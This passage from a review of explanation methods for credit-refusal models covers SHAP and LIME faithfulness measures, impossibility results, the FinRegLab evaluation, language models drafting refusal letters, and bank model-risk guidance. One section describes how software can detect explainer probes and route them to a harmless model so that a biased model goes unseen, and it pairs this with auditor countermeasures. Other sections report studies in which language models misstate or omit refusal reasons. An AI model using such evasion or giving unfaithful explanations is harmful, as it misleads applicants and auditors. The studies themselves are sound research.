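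Shanklin and colleagues built a small example in which all three measures disagree. In credit terms, suppose a refused applicant has four problems, A to D, and a risk score of 20. Fixing just one problem lowers the score by 12 for A, 3 for B, 2 for C or 1 for D. If only two problems remain, the score is 1 for A and B, 7 for B and C, 6 for C and D, and 5 for A and D. The table compares three attributions. The infidelity test fixes one problem at a time, and the other two measures use each attribution's two largest factors.

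| Attribution to A, B, C, D | Two largest | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A and B | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B and C | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C and D | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The lists "B and C" and "C and D" rank differently on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Keeping only B and C lowers the score by 13, to 7, while keeping only C and D lowers it by 14, to 6, so "B and C" is better on sufficiency. Removing B and C leaves A and D and lowers the score by 15, to 5, while removing C and D leaves A and B and lowers it by 19, to 1, so "C and D" is better on comprehensiveness.

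The attribution in the top row perfectly predicts the effect of each individual fix, yet it does worst on the other two measures. Fixing A helps most, but A and B by themselves hardly raise the score. The case is contrived, so it proves only that such reversals can happen.

A good result can also be misleading. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a way to game sufficiency and comprehensiveness with software that adjusts the model's output when it detects that words have been cut from a text. On one dataset, this raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen explanations from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's accuracy score on ordinary texts stayed at 58.2. Both measures depend on how the model treats altered inputs, which may differ from how it treats real ones.

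### Three choices behind every test

Shanklin and colleagues argue that anyone who tests faithfulness has to make three choices: which altered records to compare with the original, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They write this as

faithfulness = 𝒜 [ ℓ(ω; s) ], over comparisons ω drawn from ν

where ν supplies the comparisons, ℓ grades the model's response to each one, and 𝒜 combines the grades. For infidelity, ν is the chosen range of random changes, ℓ is minus the squared error of the prediction, and 𝒜 is the average.

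They rewrote eight published measures in this form without changing how each ranked any pair of explanations. Infidelity and one other measure require the attribution's numbers to match changes in the score. Comprehensiveness and two others require the score to change when the tester alters the inputs named in the explanation. Sufficiency and the remaining two require the named inputs to maintain the score on their own, or the unnamed inputs to have little effect on it.

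All eight measures use the same evidence, the model's scores, but each defines a different quantity. Shanklin and colleagues reject the view that researchers have rival ideas of faithfulness, as people have rival ideas of fairness. They also reject the view that the measures are imperfect gauges of a single quantity and would agree if measurement improved. In their view, the requirement to be faithful is incomplete until someone specifies what the explanation claims, which depends on what people will use it for.

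Their case against rival ideas is partly circular. The framework admits only tests based on the model's scores, so it excludes the view that a faithful explanation must follow the steps inside the model. They limit their conclusion to the kinds of measure they studied. But their practical advice doesn't depend on this argument. A firm that reports a faithfulness figure should also report the three choices behind it and its reasons for them.

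### The framework applied to refusal letters

Shanklin and colleagues applied their framework to Wells Fargo's baseline Shapley procedure, which gives the factors with the largest Shapley values as reasons. They looked for a faithfulness test that ranks letters exactly as this procedure does, and found one.

The tester replaces a group of the applicant's factors with the reference's values, then records how far the risk score falls and what share of the letter's reasons were in the group. After doing this for every possible group, the tester calculates the correlation between the two figures. A letter does well if the score tends to fall further when the group contains more of its reasons. The groups have unequal weights. With four factors, each single factor and each group of three counts twice as much as each pair.

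Among letters of a given length, the one that scores best on this test always names the factors with the largest Shapley values. A bank that used the procedure and then validated its letters with this test would therefore get the top score every time, even if its letters were poor by another standard. The exercise is useful because it reveals the choices hidden in the procedure, two of which Shanklin and colleagues examine.

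The first is the reference. They give three reasons for using one near the cutoff: the earlier argument that a letter should explain why the lender didn't approve the applicant, the aim of showing people where they fell short, and the official commentary, whose first example uses applicants who only just passed. The commentary is weaker support than it looks, because its other example uses the average of all applicants, but the other two reasons hold without it.

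The treatment of joint effects is harder to justify. Shapley values split them equally, which makes sense if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of responsibility for the score. But US law doesn't define the phrase that way, and since a lender needn't describe how a factor counted against the applicant, its letter reports no shares. Equal sharing can also work against the aim of helping people find errors, as in the earlier four-factor example, where it kept a more useful correction out of the letter. Ranking factors by the effect of fixing each one alone has its own failures, so Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open. A lender that uses Shapley values should therefore be able to give a reason, beyond the mathematics, why equal sharing suits a refusal letter.

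### A factor's share of the score and what it reveals about default

The letter about the $400 debt was faithful to the model, but it was wrong about Joan because the debt was another woman's. Even when the data are correct, a faithful explanation of the model can give a poor idea of why a customer is likely to default.

Sudjianto and Burakov separate a factor's share of the score from the information it adds about default. They define the added information as

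W = log-odds of default given the whole record − log-odds given everything except this factor

In their illustration, 10% of applicants with a certain payment history, file age and so on will default. Once the lender also knows this applicant's card balances and limits, the estimate rises to 20%. The odds rise from 1 to 9 to 1 to 4, a factor of 2.25, so W is the natural logarithm of 2.25, or 0.81. W doesn't require a reference customer because it compares the odds with and without a piece of information.

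They wrote the formula for default in their simulation, so they could calculate W almost exactly. Refused applicants' scores differed from those of people who had narrowly passed by an average of 1.48, and card debt accounted for 0.42 of that 1.48. But card debt added only 0.19 to what the rest of the record already showed, because missed payments and inquiries reflect much of the same financial stress.

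For the applicant whose leading reason changed with the reference, the true values of W were 2.01 for the delinquency and 1.05 for card debt, so both were bad signs and the delinquency was the worse one. Yet card debt looked slightly favourable in one comparison and ranked ahead of the delinquency in the other. Both attributions correctly divide up a difference in scores, but neither measures what the factors indicate about default.

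A refusal letter has to describe what the lender scored, so W would be the wrong basis for it. The duplicate indicators of one missed payment would each have a W of zero, even if the model relied heavily on both. W is more useful for checking whether the model's scores are well founded, but it depends on the population used to calculate it. Lenders see repayment only for customers they approved. In the simulation, calculating W from approved customers alone raised the average W for card debt among refused applicants by 0.54.

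*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) draws a similar distinction between the two definitions of a SHAP value. It recommends the marginal definition for explaining a bank's refusal. It recommends the conditional definition, which spreads importance among related inputs, for learning about the world, such as finding which genes affect how a cancer responds to drugs.

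To support the advice on lending, they trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's inputs by each definition, then followed each ranking, setting the inputs to the average one at a time. The estimated risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. The test was almost certain to favour that ranking, because in a linear model an input's marginal value is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly how far the score moves when that input is set to the average.

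*Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects that being "true to the model" means considering the model apart from the setting in which people use it, which doesn't help in judging its effect on real populations. If a model never receives an applicant's race, the marginal definition gives race a value of zero, even if other inputs act as proxies for it. The conditional definition can reveal the connection, as Chen and colleagues themselves point out. A lender may therefore need one kind of attribution for its letters and another for its discrimination checks.

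### What an attribution can't reveal about nearby changes

Suppose an applicant uses 60% of their card limits, the reference uses 20%, and their records are otherwise identical. In both model A and model B, the applicant's log-odds are 2 higher, so utilisation gets an attribution of 2. In model A, risk rises steadily from 20% to 60% utilisation. In model B, the difference in log-odds reaches 3 at 50% and then falls back to 2 at 60%. Paying down the cards to 55% would therefore lower the applicant's risk in model A but raise it in model B.

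*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem affects every attribution method that has two common properties, completeness and linearity. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score of the reference. It is linear if, when the score is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the attribution it would have got alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

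In the theorem, someone sees only the attribution and has to guess which of two ways the model behaves near the applicant's record, such as whether risk rises or falls with utilisation. Sensitivity and specificity are the chances of guessing correctly when one behaviour or the other is the true one, each taken for the least favourable model. The result is

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for each, so no rule for interpreting the attribution can guarantee better results than guessing.

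The theorem has two main assumptions. The first is that the input can vary continuously around the applicant's value, with some of the reference data outside that neighbourhood. The second is that the type of model is flexible enough to behave in any given way near the applicant without restricting how it behaves elsewhere. Reasonably large neural networks are flexible enough, but linear models aren't, because their slope is the same everywhere. The theorem as stated doesn't cover boosted trees, because their output changes in steps, but one could also build models A and B from step functions.

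A lender can rule out model B by constraining its model so that higher utilisation never lowers the risk. Even then, a small reduction in utilisation may not lower the risk. For example, a constrained model could raise the risk by 2 as utilisation rises from 20% to 40% and then keep it flat. The attribution would still be 2, but paying down to 45% would not reduce the risk.

The theorem concerns the worst-case model, so it doesn't show how often attributions mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied a family of simple curves, axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn at random from a normal distribution. Under their assumptions about the reference, the sign of the attribution disagreed with the direction of the curve for between a quarter and a half of these curves. Their experiments with neural networks, including one on credit approval data, mostly gave similar results.

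They propose running the model on many altered records and looking at the results. If the model's output can't change faster than some known rate, the tester can calculate how many runs are enough. In their example, the tester wants at least a 90% chance of noticing when a 5% change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1%. Their formula gives about 20,000 runs for ten inputs that change together, but only five for a single input. A bank owns its model, so it can easily run this test for the few factors named in a letter.

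### High Shapley values for irrelevant inputs

In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) use logic to criticize Shapley values. They look for the smallest sets of inputs whose values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other inputs take. An input that belongs to none of these sets is irrelevant to the decision.

Their example has four yes-or-no inputs. The model outputs 1 only if input 1 is "no" and exactly one of the other three is "yes". For a record with four noes, the output is 0. It would be 0 whatever input 1 was, as long as the other three stayed at "no", so input 1 is irrelevant. Yet its Shapley value is 0.172, larger in size than the −0.120 for each of the others.

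The cause is the set of records used for comparison. Marques-Silva and Huang average over all 16 possible records, treating them as equally likely. Only 3 of the 16 produce an output of 1, and all three have "no" for input 1. Learning that input 1 is "no" therefore doubles the average output, from 3/16 to 3/8. The Shapley value reflects this general tendency, which has no bearing on a record whose other three inputs are all "no".

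They then checked every possible model with four yes-or-no inputs, except the two that always give the same answer. In 61.7% of the models, an irrelevant input outranked a relevant one for at least one record. This figure overstates how common the problem is, because each model has 16 records. Their counts imply that it affected about 10% of all cases, and that an irrelevant input ranked first in about 0.16%. Most of these models look nothing like a credit model, so neither figure is an estimate for lending.

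Later papers extended the result. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) covers yes-or-no models with any number of inputs, and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) describes examples with continuous inputs and scores. But *The Explanation Game* (2025), from the same line of research, attributes the fault to v(S), the rule for scoring a record when some inputs are absent. It keeps Shapley's averaging formula and proposes a different v.

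This diagnosis gives lenders a partial defence, because they can choose which records to compare against. Suppose a lender compares the record with four noes only with the three records that got the opposite output. All three have "no" for input 1, so input 1 gets exactly zero and each of the other inputs gets −1/3. This removes the anomaly here, but in other models an irrelevant input can still get a share under this kind of comparison.

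Relevance in this logical sense is also a poor guide to the main reasons for a refusal. On Joan's scorecard, her debt, utilisation and inquiries together guarantee that she fails, because even with the oldest possible account she would score only 155. If only her debt and utilisation were held fixed, she could still reach 165 and pass, so her inquiries are relevant. A similar calculation shows that the age of her oldest account is relevant too. The test can exclude irrelevant inputs, but here it excludes none, so it can't be used to choose which two belong in the letter.

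Near-duplicate inputs create a separate limit. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete, where "complete" means that the ranking puts every pair of inputs in order. The proof relies on the fact that equally good models can use such inputs differently. One model may rely more on the number of late payments and another on the amount overdue. A ranking faithful to each model has to change when the lender switches models, and the only way to keep it stable is to declare a tie. This limit is manageable for a lender, because its letter has to describe only the model that scored the applicant. The lender can also group the two inputs into one reason.

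### The defence of a narrower question

Defenders of Shapley values can accept most of these results. Chen and colleagues argue that having two definitions isn't a flaw, because each is meaningful in its proper context. Sudjianto and Burakov claim only that an exact attribution accounts for the comparison the lender chose, and say explicitly that it doesn't justify that choice.

On this view, an attribution measures only how much each factor contributes to the score difference between this applicant and these approved customers, with any joint effect split equally among the factors that produce it. The measurement is exact, and anyone with access to the model can check it. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't contradict it, because the theorem is about whether a small change to the applicant's current record would help.

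This is a good defence of the calculation in the bank's files. It works less well for the letter, because the customer never sees the question the calculation answers. Most people who read "high card utilisation" will conclude that they should pay down their cards a little, which the theorem shows is an unsafe inference. The official commentary doesn't specify which question a reason must answer. This rarely mattered for the scorecards it was written for, because once the lender has chosen a reference, a factor's share of the points difference equals the effect of fixing that factor alone.

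## How faithful are explanations of credit models in experiments?

In the main public test on American credit records, some explanation tools reliably picked out factors that mattered to a refusal, while others did little better than a random choice. Researchers have since tested whether different methods agree, whether one method gives the same reasons twice, and whether a language model can write up the reasons without changing them. Almost all of this work tests the list of factors from which a lender would write a refusal letter, rather than letters that lenders actually sent, and most of it uses public data.

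### The FinRegLab and Stanford evaluation

FinRegLab ran the main test with researchers from Stanford's business school and published updated results in July 2023 in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023). The researchers used records from one of the three national credit bureaus, covering more than 600,000 people who had applied for a credit card in late 2011 or early 2012. They trained models to predict a serious default within two years. The two simple models, a logistic regression and a small neural network, used 44 inputs, while the two complex models, a boosted tree model and a larger neural network, used 652.

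Seven companies that sell explanation tools joined the project: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. Five of them supplied reasons for refusals, and the research team added four versions of open-source tools. Each tool had to identify four factors behind each of 3,000 refusals, defined as cases with an estimated default probability above 10%.

Nobody knew the correct four factors, so Blattner and Spiess checked the answers indirectly. In their neighbour test, they looked for the other applicant whose values on the four factors were closest to the refused person's. If those factors drove the refusal, the model should refuse the neighbour too. In their perturbation test, they changed the four factors, in the applicant's favour where possible, and measured how far the estimated risk fell. The two tests resemble sufficiency and comprehensiveness, except that the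 neighbour test uses real people instead of artificial records.

The table gives average results. A good tool has few approved neighbours and a large fall in risk.

| How the tool chose its four factors | Neighbours approved, complex models | Neighbours approved, logistic regression | Change in risk, complex models | Change in risk, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, ranked by harm to the applicant | 4% | 9% | −4 points | −7 points |
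| LIME | 28% | 18% | +1 point | −12 points |
| At random | 33% | 27% | 0 | +1 point |

On the complex models, LIME did only slightly better than a random choice of factors. Changing the factors it named slightly raised the average applicant's risk, although a version of the test that allowed only favourable changes gave similar results overall. On the logistic regression, changing the factors LIME named lowered risk more than changing those SHAP named. Blattner and Spiess think this may be because LIME fits a straight line to the model, which works well when the model is already close to linear.

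Two more SHAP tools, one of them commercial, ranked factors by the size of their contribution, regardless of direction. With these tools, the complex models would have approved 15% to 24% of the neighbours, probably because a ranking by size alone can list a factor that helped the applicant as a reason for refusing her. The ranking methods may differ by only a single line of code, but the choice of method mattered more than whether a tool was commercial or open-source, which made no significant difference.

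In a harder test, changing the factors that the better tools identified always lowered the risk by more than changing the inputs most closely correlated with those factors. For LIME, this was true in 56% of comparisons on the complex models.

Even so, the effects were small. Changing the four factors named by the better SHAP tools would have led the complex models to approve only 13% of refused applicants. Many applicants were far from the cutoff, and four inputs out of 652 have little effect on the score. A lender's letter could therefore name the four most important inputs and still leave most of the refusal unexplained. The neighbour test also has a weakness. People who match on four factors tend to match on related ones, so a tool can do well by naming an input closely related to the one that mattered most.

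Blattner and Spiess also asked companies what changes applicants could realistically make to be approved within a year. The proposed changes worked for 80% of applicants refused by the logistic regression, but for only 36% with the boosted tree model and 27% with the larger neural network. For those two models, the companies proposed an average of 62 and 137 changes per person, too many to fit in a letter. For about a third of applicants, the proposed changes had no factor in common with the four reasons that the same company had given.

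These results show that a lender with a complex model can find relevant factors if it chooses and sets up its tool well, but not that the resulting notices would be accurate. The bureau had required the researchers to hide the names of many inputs, so the companies couldn't turn factors into reason codes, and the models were much less refined than a lender's own would be.

JPMorgan Chase, the Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth and Flourish Ventures supported the project. According to FinRegLab, people from about 45 institutions, including lenders, technology firms and advocacy groups, served on the project's advisory board and working groups, and regulators attended as observers. A bank and a card network stand to gain if supervisors come to trust these tools, but the results include clear failures. The results don't show which company produced each one, so a lender can't use them to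 choose a supplier.

### Good tools that disagree

Two tools that both perform well can still give different reasons for the same refusal. Blattner and Spiess compared the better SHAP tools in pairs and found that two tools shared an average of 1.79 out of four factors on the complex models and 2.38 on the logistic regression. Pairs of LIME tools shared an average of 0.31 on the complex models and 1.14 on the logistic regression.

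Blattner and Spiess conclude that most of the disagreement among good tools comes from very fine-grained inputs, such as separate measures of payments 30, 60 and 90 days late, and goes away when one allows for related inputs. Their figures only partly support this. When they sorted inputs into 14 categories by type of information, such as credit limit or severe delinquency, the overlap on the complex models rose from 1.79 to 2.25. It reached 3.10 only with four categories based on loan type, which are so broad that the average pair of tools, good or bad, agreed on 3.51. The factors that two good tools listed in the same position were related but far from interchangeable, with an average correlation of 0.45, against 0.17 for random pairs of inputs.

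A lender's letter can be correct even if another tool would have produced a different one. Disagreement between tools is a bigger problem for the official commentary's test, which lets a lender use any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of its example methods. If two respectable tools share fewer than half of their reasons, it is hard to see how both could always pass. The result depends largely on whether one compares raw inputs or the broader reasons a customer would read.

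Krishna and colleagues had already named this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). They found that explanation methods disagreed more on German Credit, a public set of 1,000 loan applications from the 1970s, than on COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants. Two methods put the same factor in the same position less often as the researchers compared more of the top factors. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises the results as median rank correlations below 0.5, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship.

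Pratama and Tseng (2026) report a similar result in a newer credit study, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*. They trained a combination of five models on a public set of 32,581 loan applications, then used SHAP and LIME to rank its inputs by overall importance. The two rankings shared eight of their top ten inputs but only one of their top three. LIME ranked owning a home first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. These rankings cover many applicants, so they don't show how often letters based on the two methods would differ for the same person.

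*Local Additive Feature Attribution* objects that much of this disagreement is to be expected, because methods that use different references, or fill in absent inputs differently, calculate different quantities. A difference shows that a method is unstable only if everything else was the same. This is a fair objection to using the disagreement figures as error rates, but it doesn't help a lender decide which quantity its letter should report.

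Pratama and Tseng also found a case where an accurate attribution could mislead. Their data included a loan grade that already reflected the borrower's past defaults. The combined model relied heavily on the grade, so the separate record of past defaults ranked sixteenth out of 17 inputs. A letter based on these attributions would tell the customer that the lender had graded her badly, but would leave out the defaults that contributed to the grade.

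### Running it again

Some methods, such as Kernel SHAP, rely on random sampling, so a second run can give different values for the same applicant and model. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports five runs on a neural network trained on Give Me Some Credit, the public lending data that Cheon and colleagues also used. Between two runs for the same person, the leading factor differed in 43% of cases under one sampling scheme and 32% under another. The leading factor rarely changed on German Credit, where the usual one came first about 96% of the time.

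The two sets of values were almost identical by a standard measure of distance, so a validator who compared only the numbers would have missed the change in the reasons. Small changes can reorder the list when several factors have nearly equal values. Lenders can avoid this source of error by calculating the values exactly, as baseline Shapley does. Fixing the random seed would also make the result repeatable, but the choice between two nearly tied factors would still be arbitrary.

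Retraining the model can also change the reasons. In one experiment in *The Attribution Impossibility*, researchers trained 50 models on the same data with different random seeds. The order of 23% of input pairs was unstable across the models, and this figure was 37% when the test data varied too.

The most important inputs are often steadier. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compares 100 models of credit card default, in which the customer's credit limit ranked first 96 times and second 4 times. Inputs in the middle of the ranking changed position much more. But these rankings cover all customers together, and a refused applicant's main problem may well be something that matters little for most people, such as a bankruptcy. A stable overall ranking is therefore only limited evidence that explanations for individual applicants are stable.

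Blattner and Spiess have better evidence about individuals. Their boosted tree model and larger neural network predicted default about equally well. Yet when they used the same SHAP tool to explain both models' scores for the same applicant, the two lists of four factors had an average of only 1.2 (30%) in common. In the simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov, rebuilding a boosted model with other software rarely changed the leading reason. But they compared models of the same type and used six groups of inputs instead of hundreds of separate ones, and both choices probably made the leading reason more stable.

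None of this makes a letter inaccurate, but someone who reapplies after the lender updates its model may get different reasons even though her record has not changed.

The score itself may also be unstable. When Pratama and Tseng randomly changed their applicants' data by about 1%, the estimated default probability moved by an average of 7.8 percentage points, and by 33 in the worst case. Any faithful explanation of such a model would have to be unstable too.

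### Making a biased model look harmless

The experiments so far assume that the lender wants accurate explanations. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that someone can hide a model's bias by making its LIME and SHAP explanations look harmless. Both methods run the model on altered records, many of which do not resemble any real customer's. A dishonest lender can add software that detects these records and sends them to a harmless model, while the biased model still scores real applicants. The explanations then mostly describe the harmless model.

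This shows a weakness in the methods but is not evidence that any lender has exploited it. A lender that tried to exploit it would also leave proof of its intent in its own code.

Bordt and colleagues argued in 2022 that post-hoc explanations fail where the explainer has an interest in the result. A lender that preferred not to mention some factor could try several defensible reference points or groupings of inputs and keep the most convenient one, and each letter would still rest on a correct calculation. Shanklin and colleagues point out that a notice meant to discourage discrimination can't do so if the lender can give an innocuous reason instead of the real one.

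An auditor who sees only the explanations has no way to detect either practice. To check them properly, the auditor would need:

- the model and code that the lender actually runs, including anything that sorts records before scoring them;
- logs of real applications, with their scores and the letters sent, to confirm that this is the model that made the decisions;
- the explanation software, with its reference, settings, groups and reason codes, and a history of changes to them;
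- the ability to score records of the auditor's own choosing.

The neighbour test is useful here because it uses only real applicants. Suppose a hidden model refuses people because of where they live, while the letters cite recent inquiries. The auditor can search the logs for other applicants with similar inquiries. If the lender approved many of them, inquiries alone can't explain the refusals. The trick described by Slack and colleagues wouldn't affect this test, since the logs contain no artificial records for the software to detect.

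### Language models that write the reasons

A lender could give its list of factors to a language model and have it write the letter. Such models can copy the list easily. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, gave GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rankings of factors based on 500 LendingClub loans and two credit models. Of 3,000 answers, all but one reproduced the ranking perfectly. The exception changed "delinquencies in past 2 years" to "past 2 months". But the answers listed only the factors' names, so they did not test whether the language models could correctly state whether each factor raised or lowered the predicted risk.

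Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, asked five language models for full explanations. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on each of four public data sets, including German Credit, from which they took 100 refused applicants. The language models received each applicant's record and the three factors with the largest SHAP values, whether those factors had raised or lowered the risk. Another language model then extracted each explanation's claims, and software compared them with the original figures. The researchers checked 100 extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct.

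The table shows the results for German Credit.

| Language model | Direction of effect correct | Order of factors correct | Customer's data correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.0% | 84.0% | 98.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.7% | 93.0% | 100% |
| Mistral Large | 81.0% | 72.3% | 90.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 67.8% | 70.3% | 91.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.5% | 74.0% | 96.1% |

Across the four data sets, 86% of the errors about direction presented a factor that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavourable decision. In the German data, having no checking account counted in an applicant's favour, contrary to common assumptions about lending. GPT-4o mini got this and two similar facts wrong every time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 got them right in 80% to 94% of cases.

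The researchers had chosen the three factors by size alone, regardless of whether they counted for or against the applicant. The poorer SHAP tools in the FinRegLab evaluation had the same weakness. A lender that passed on only the factors that counted against the applicant would make this mistake much less likely. More expensive language models were also more accurate, so newer ones may do better.

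Errors of this kind can affect some groups more than others. GPT-4o mini named the checking account as the leading factor regardless of the SHAP values. The checking account was the leading factor more often for men than for women, so the explanations identified the leading factor correctly for 90% of men but only 65% of women. The sample included only 40 women. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, faithfulness did not differ significantly between groups on any data set.

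Pratama and Tseng describe a single failure in more detail. Their applicant wanted to borrow $92,000, a full year's income, for a business venture, and the credit model estimated a 94% chance of default. The explanation generated by Phi-2, a language model, attributed this risk to the applicant's age, income and venture plans, all of which had slightly lowered the estimate. It omitted the size of the loan, which had raised the estimate most. One case can't show how often this happens, and Phi-2 is very small by current standards. But the researchers had instructed it to translate the supplied factors and infer nothing else, so instructions alone were not enough to prevent the error.

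They recommend checking every explanation automatically before sending it. Software can confirm that each factor named was on the supplied list, that its direction is correct and that the explanation mentions the largest factor. If the text fails, the lender sends a standard template instead. For an American notice, a lender might reasonably ask why it needs the language model at all, since fixed reason codes can't reverse a factor's direction unless somebody wrote them incorrectly.

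### A true reason that is not enough

An explanation can pass all of these checks and still leave out something the customer needs. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tested 20 language models on refusals made by fixed rules for access to computer systems and eligibility for American public benefits. The study didn't cover credit, but lenders also use rules that lead to automatic refusal.

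In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the limit and also owned a suitable home, either of which was enough to disqualify them. The language model correctly cited the assets but left out the home. If the family had followed this explanation, it would have reduced its assets, reapplied and been refused again.

When several rules applied, explanations often gave a true reason for the refusal but named nothing that, if corrected, would have changed the outcome. This was true of 37% of the 17,859 explanations that fully stated at least one true reason. The strongest models did much better, with 92% to 99% of their explanations naming something whose correction would have changed the outcome. Asking for every rule behind the refusal also helped.

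The result matters for lenders that use one language model to check another's letters. When Arunkumar V asked such a checker whether the stated reasons were correct, it approved nearly everything. A strong checker found the failures when asked instead whether acting on the explanation would work. An American lender should also ask about omissions, because its notice must not leave out a principal reason.

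### Guessing the reasons and making the decision

Geng and colleagues also gave the language models the applicant's data, the loan's outcome and the estimated default probability, but no list of factors, and asked them to name the four factors that had mattered most to the credit model. Their answers matched 6% to 20% of the true top four for a logistic regression and 10% to 23% for a boosted tree model. Picking four of the 24 inputs at random would match 17% on average.

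Two worked examples raised the best results to 52% and 38%. The low scores are understandable, since a language model that can't run the credit model has to rely on general ideas about what makes a borrower risky. A lender that produced its reasons this way would send customers well-written letters that often gave the wrong reasons.

A language model can also make the credit decision and then explain it. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) tests three small open models on predicting loan repayment, among other tasks. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.59 and 0.67. The researchers then compared the reasons each model gave with SHAP values calculated from its own outputs. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) uses a similar design, with 250 cases from each data set, and treats the model's stated reasons as unverified claims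 to be checked against the SHAP values.

That attitude seems right, but the check has its own problems. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that language models have no access to the internal processes that generate their answers, and that asking for an explanation may change the decision. It also argues that tests based on altering the input don't suit these models, partly because their answers can vary between runs. If so, comparing a stated reason with SHAP wouldn't prove it true or false. A lender that let a language model decide would then struggle to show that its letters "accurately describe" the factors behind a refusal, even if every letter were correct.

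## What do supervisors expect a bank to know about its own models?

Supervisors expect a bank to understand its models well enough to notice when they go wrong. Banks call this work model risk management, and it covers testing, documenting and controlling their models. Its main purpose is to protect the bank. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the other two federal banking agencies, defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences from models. A false reason in Joan's refusal letter would breach Regulation B without making the bank's loans any riskier, so a bank could run its models prudently for years and still send out such letters.

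### From development to monitoring

Suppose Joan's bank wants to replace its scorecard with a boosted tree model. Under the American guidance, the developers start by stating what the model is for. They record their data, assumptions and judgements, and test the model on borrowers and periods they didn't use to build it. The bank adds the model to an inventory. If the developers leave, their records let somebody else maintain the model and deal with its known faults.

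Other people then look for faults in the model, a process the guidance calls "effective challenge". These reviewers need to know enough to criticise the model, be independent enough to be objective, and have enough standing to get it changed. They check whether the design makes sense and compare the model's predictions with what borrowers did. If the model predicted that 4% of a group would default and 7% did, the bank may need to recalibrate or rebuild it.

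Comparing a model's estimates with later defaults shows whether the estimates were too low, but it can't validate the reasons a bank gives for a refusal. No later event shows whether an applicant's credit inquiries counted for more than her card debt in the decision.

A bank normally validates a model before first using it. If the need is urgent, the guidance allows the bank to use the model before validating it, with tighter limits or closer monitoring. A bank that built its model for credit cards should do further analysis before using it to score car loans. Banks keep monitoring a model for as long as they use it, because customers and markets change.

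The same principles apply to a model from a vendor, even if the vendor keeps the code and data secret. The bank should still learn how the vendor designed the model and what data was used to develop it, and keep checking that the model's results are accurate.

How thoroughly a bank does all this depends on the model's materiality, which reflects its purpose and the size of the business it affects. A bank may check a model for a small loan product only lightly, but everyone refused that loan has the same right to accurate reasons as a refused mortgage applicant.

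The software that picks the reasons may not be subject to these checks. The guidance excludes simple arithmetic, and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. Subtracting Joan's points from an average and looking up a reason code seems to fit that exclusion. Shapley values are harder to classify. Under the guidance, the bank decides what controls an excluded tool needs, so a bank that keeps its reason software out of the inventory might never validate it.

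### The Financial Stability Institute's proposals

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, reviewed six sets of guidance from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US. Only a couple mentioned explainability explicitly. The rest implied it, for example where supervisors expected directors to understand models well enough to challenge them. The guidelines did not explicitly cover a firm's responsibility to the customers its models affect.

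The review also found that complexity raises a model's risk rating, and that a higher rating brings more demanding checks. Expectations for explainability are therefore strictest for the models that are hardest to explain.

Banks find it harder to understand models they buy from other companies. In the Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority's 2024 survey, half of the firms reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used, because it came from third parties. The older American guidance let a bank respond by relying more on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs and watching the output) and on comparison with other models. The much stricter Emirati standards treat a bought-in model as unfit for purpose if the firm doesn't fully understand it.

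Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five weaknesses of post-hoc methods:

- an explanation may not match how the model reached its decision;
- a small change in the data can produce a very different explanation;
- an explanation may not hold for a wider population;
- there is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete;
- a misleading explanation can look plausible.

Supervisors suggest using several explanation methods together, since one may not be informative enough for a complex model. This would help a validator, but good methods often disagree, and the bank can send the customer only one letter explaining the decision.

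Their main proposal is to let banks use some models that fall short of the usual standard of explainability. The model would have to perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones, and its shortfall in explainability would have to be limited. In return, the bank would accept safeguards such as closer monitoring, more human oversight and frequent stability tests, some run by outsiders. An automatic "circuit breaker" could stop the model in extreme conditions. The bank would also have to be ready to quickly stop using any model that could seriously harm consumers or the bank itself.

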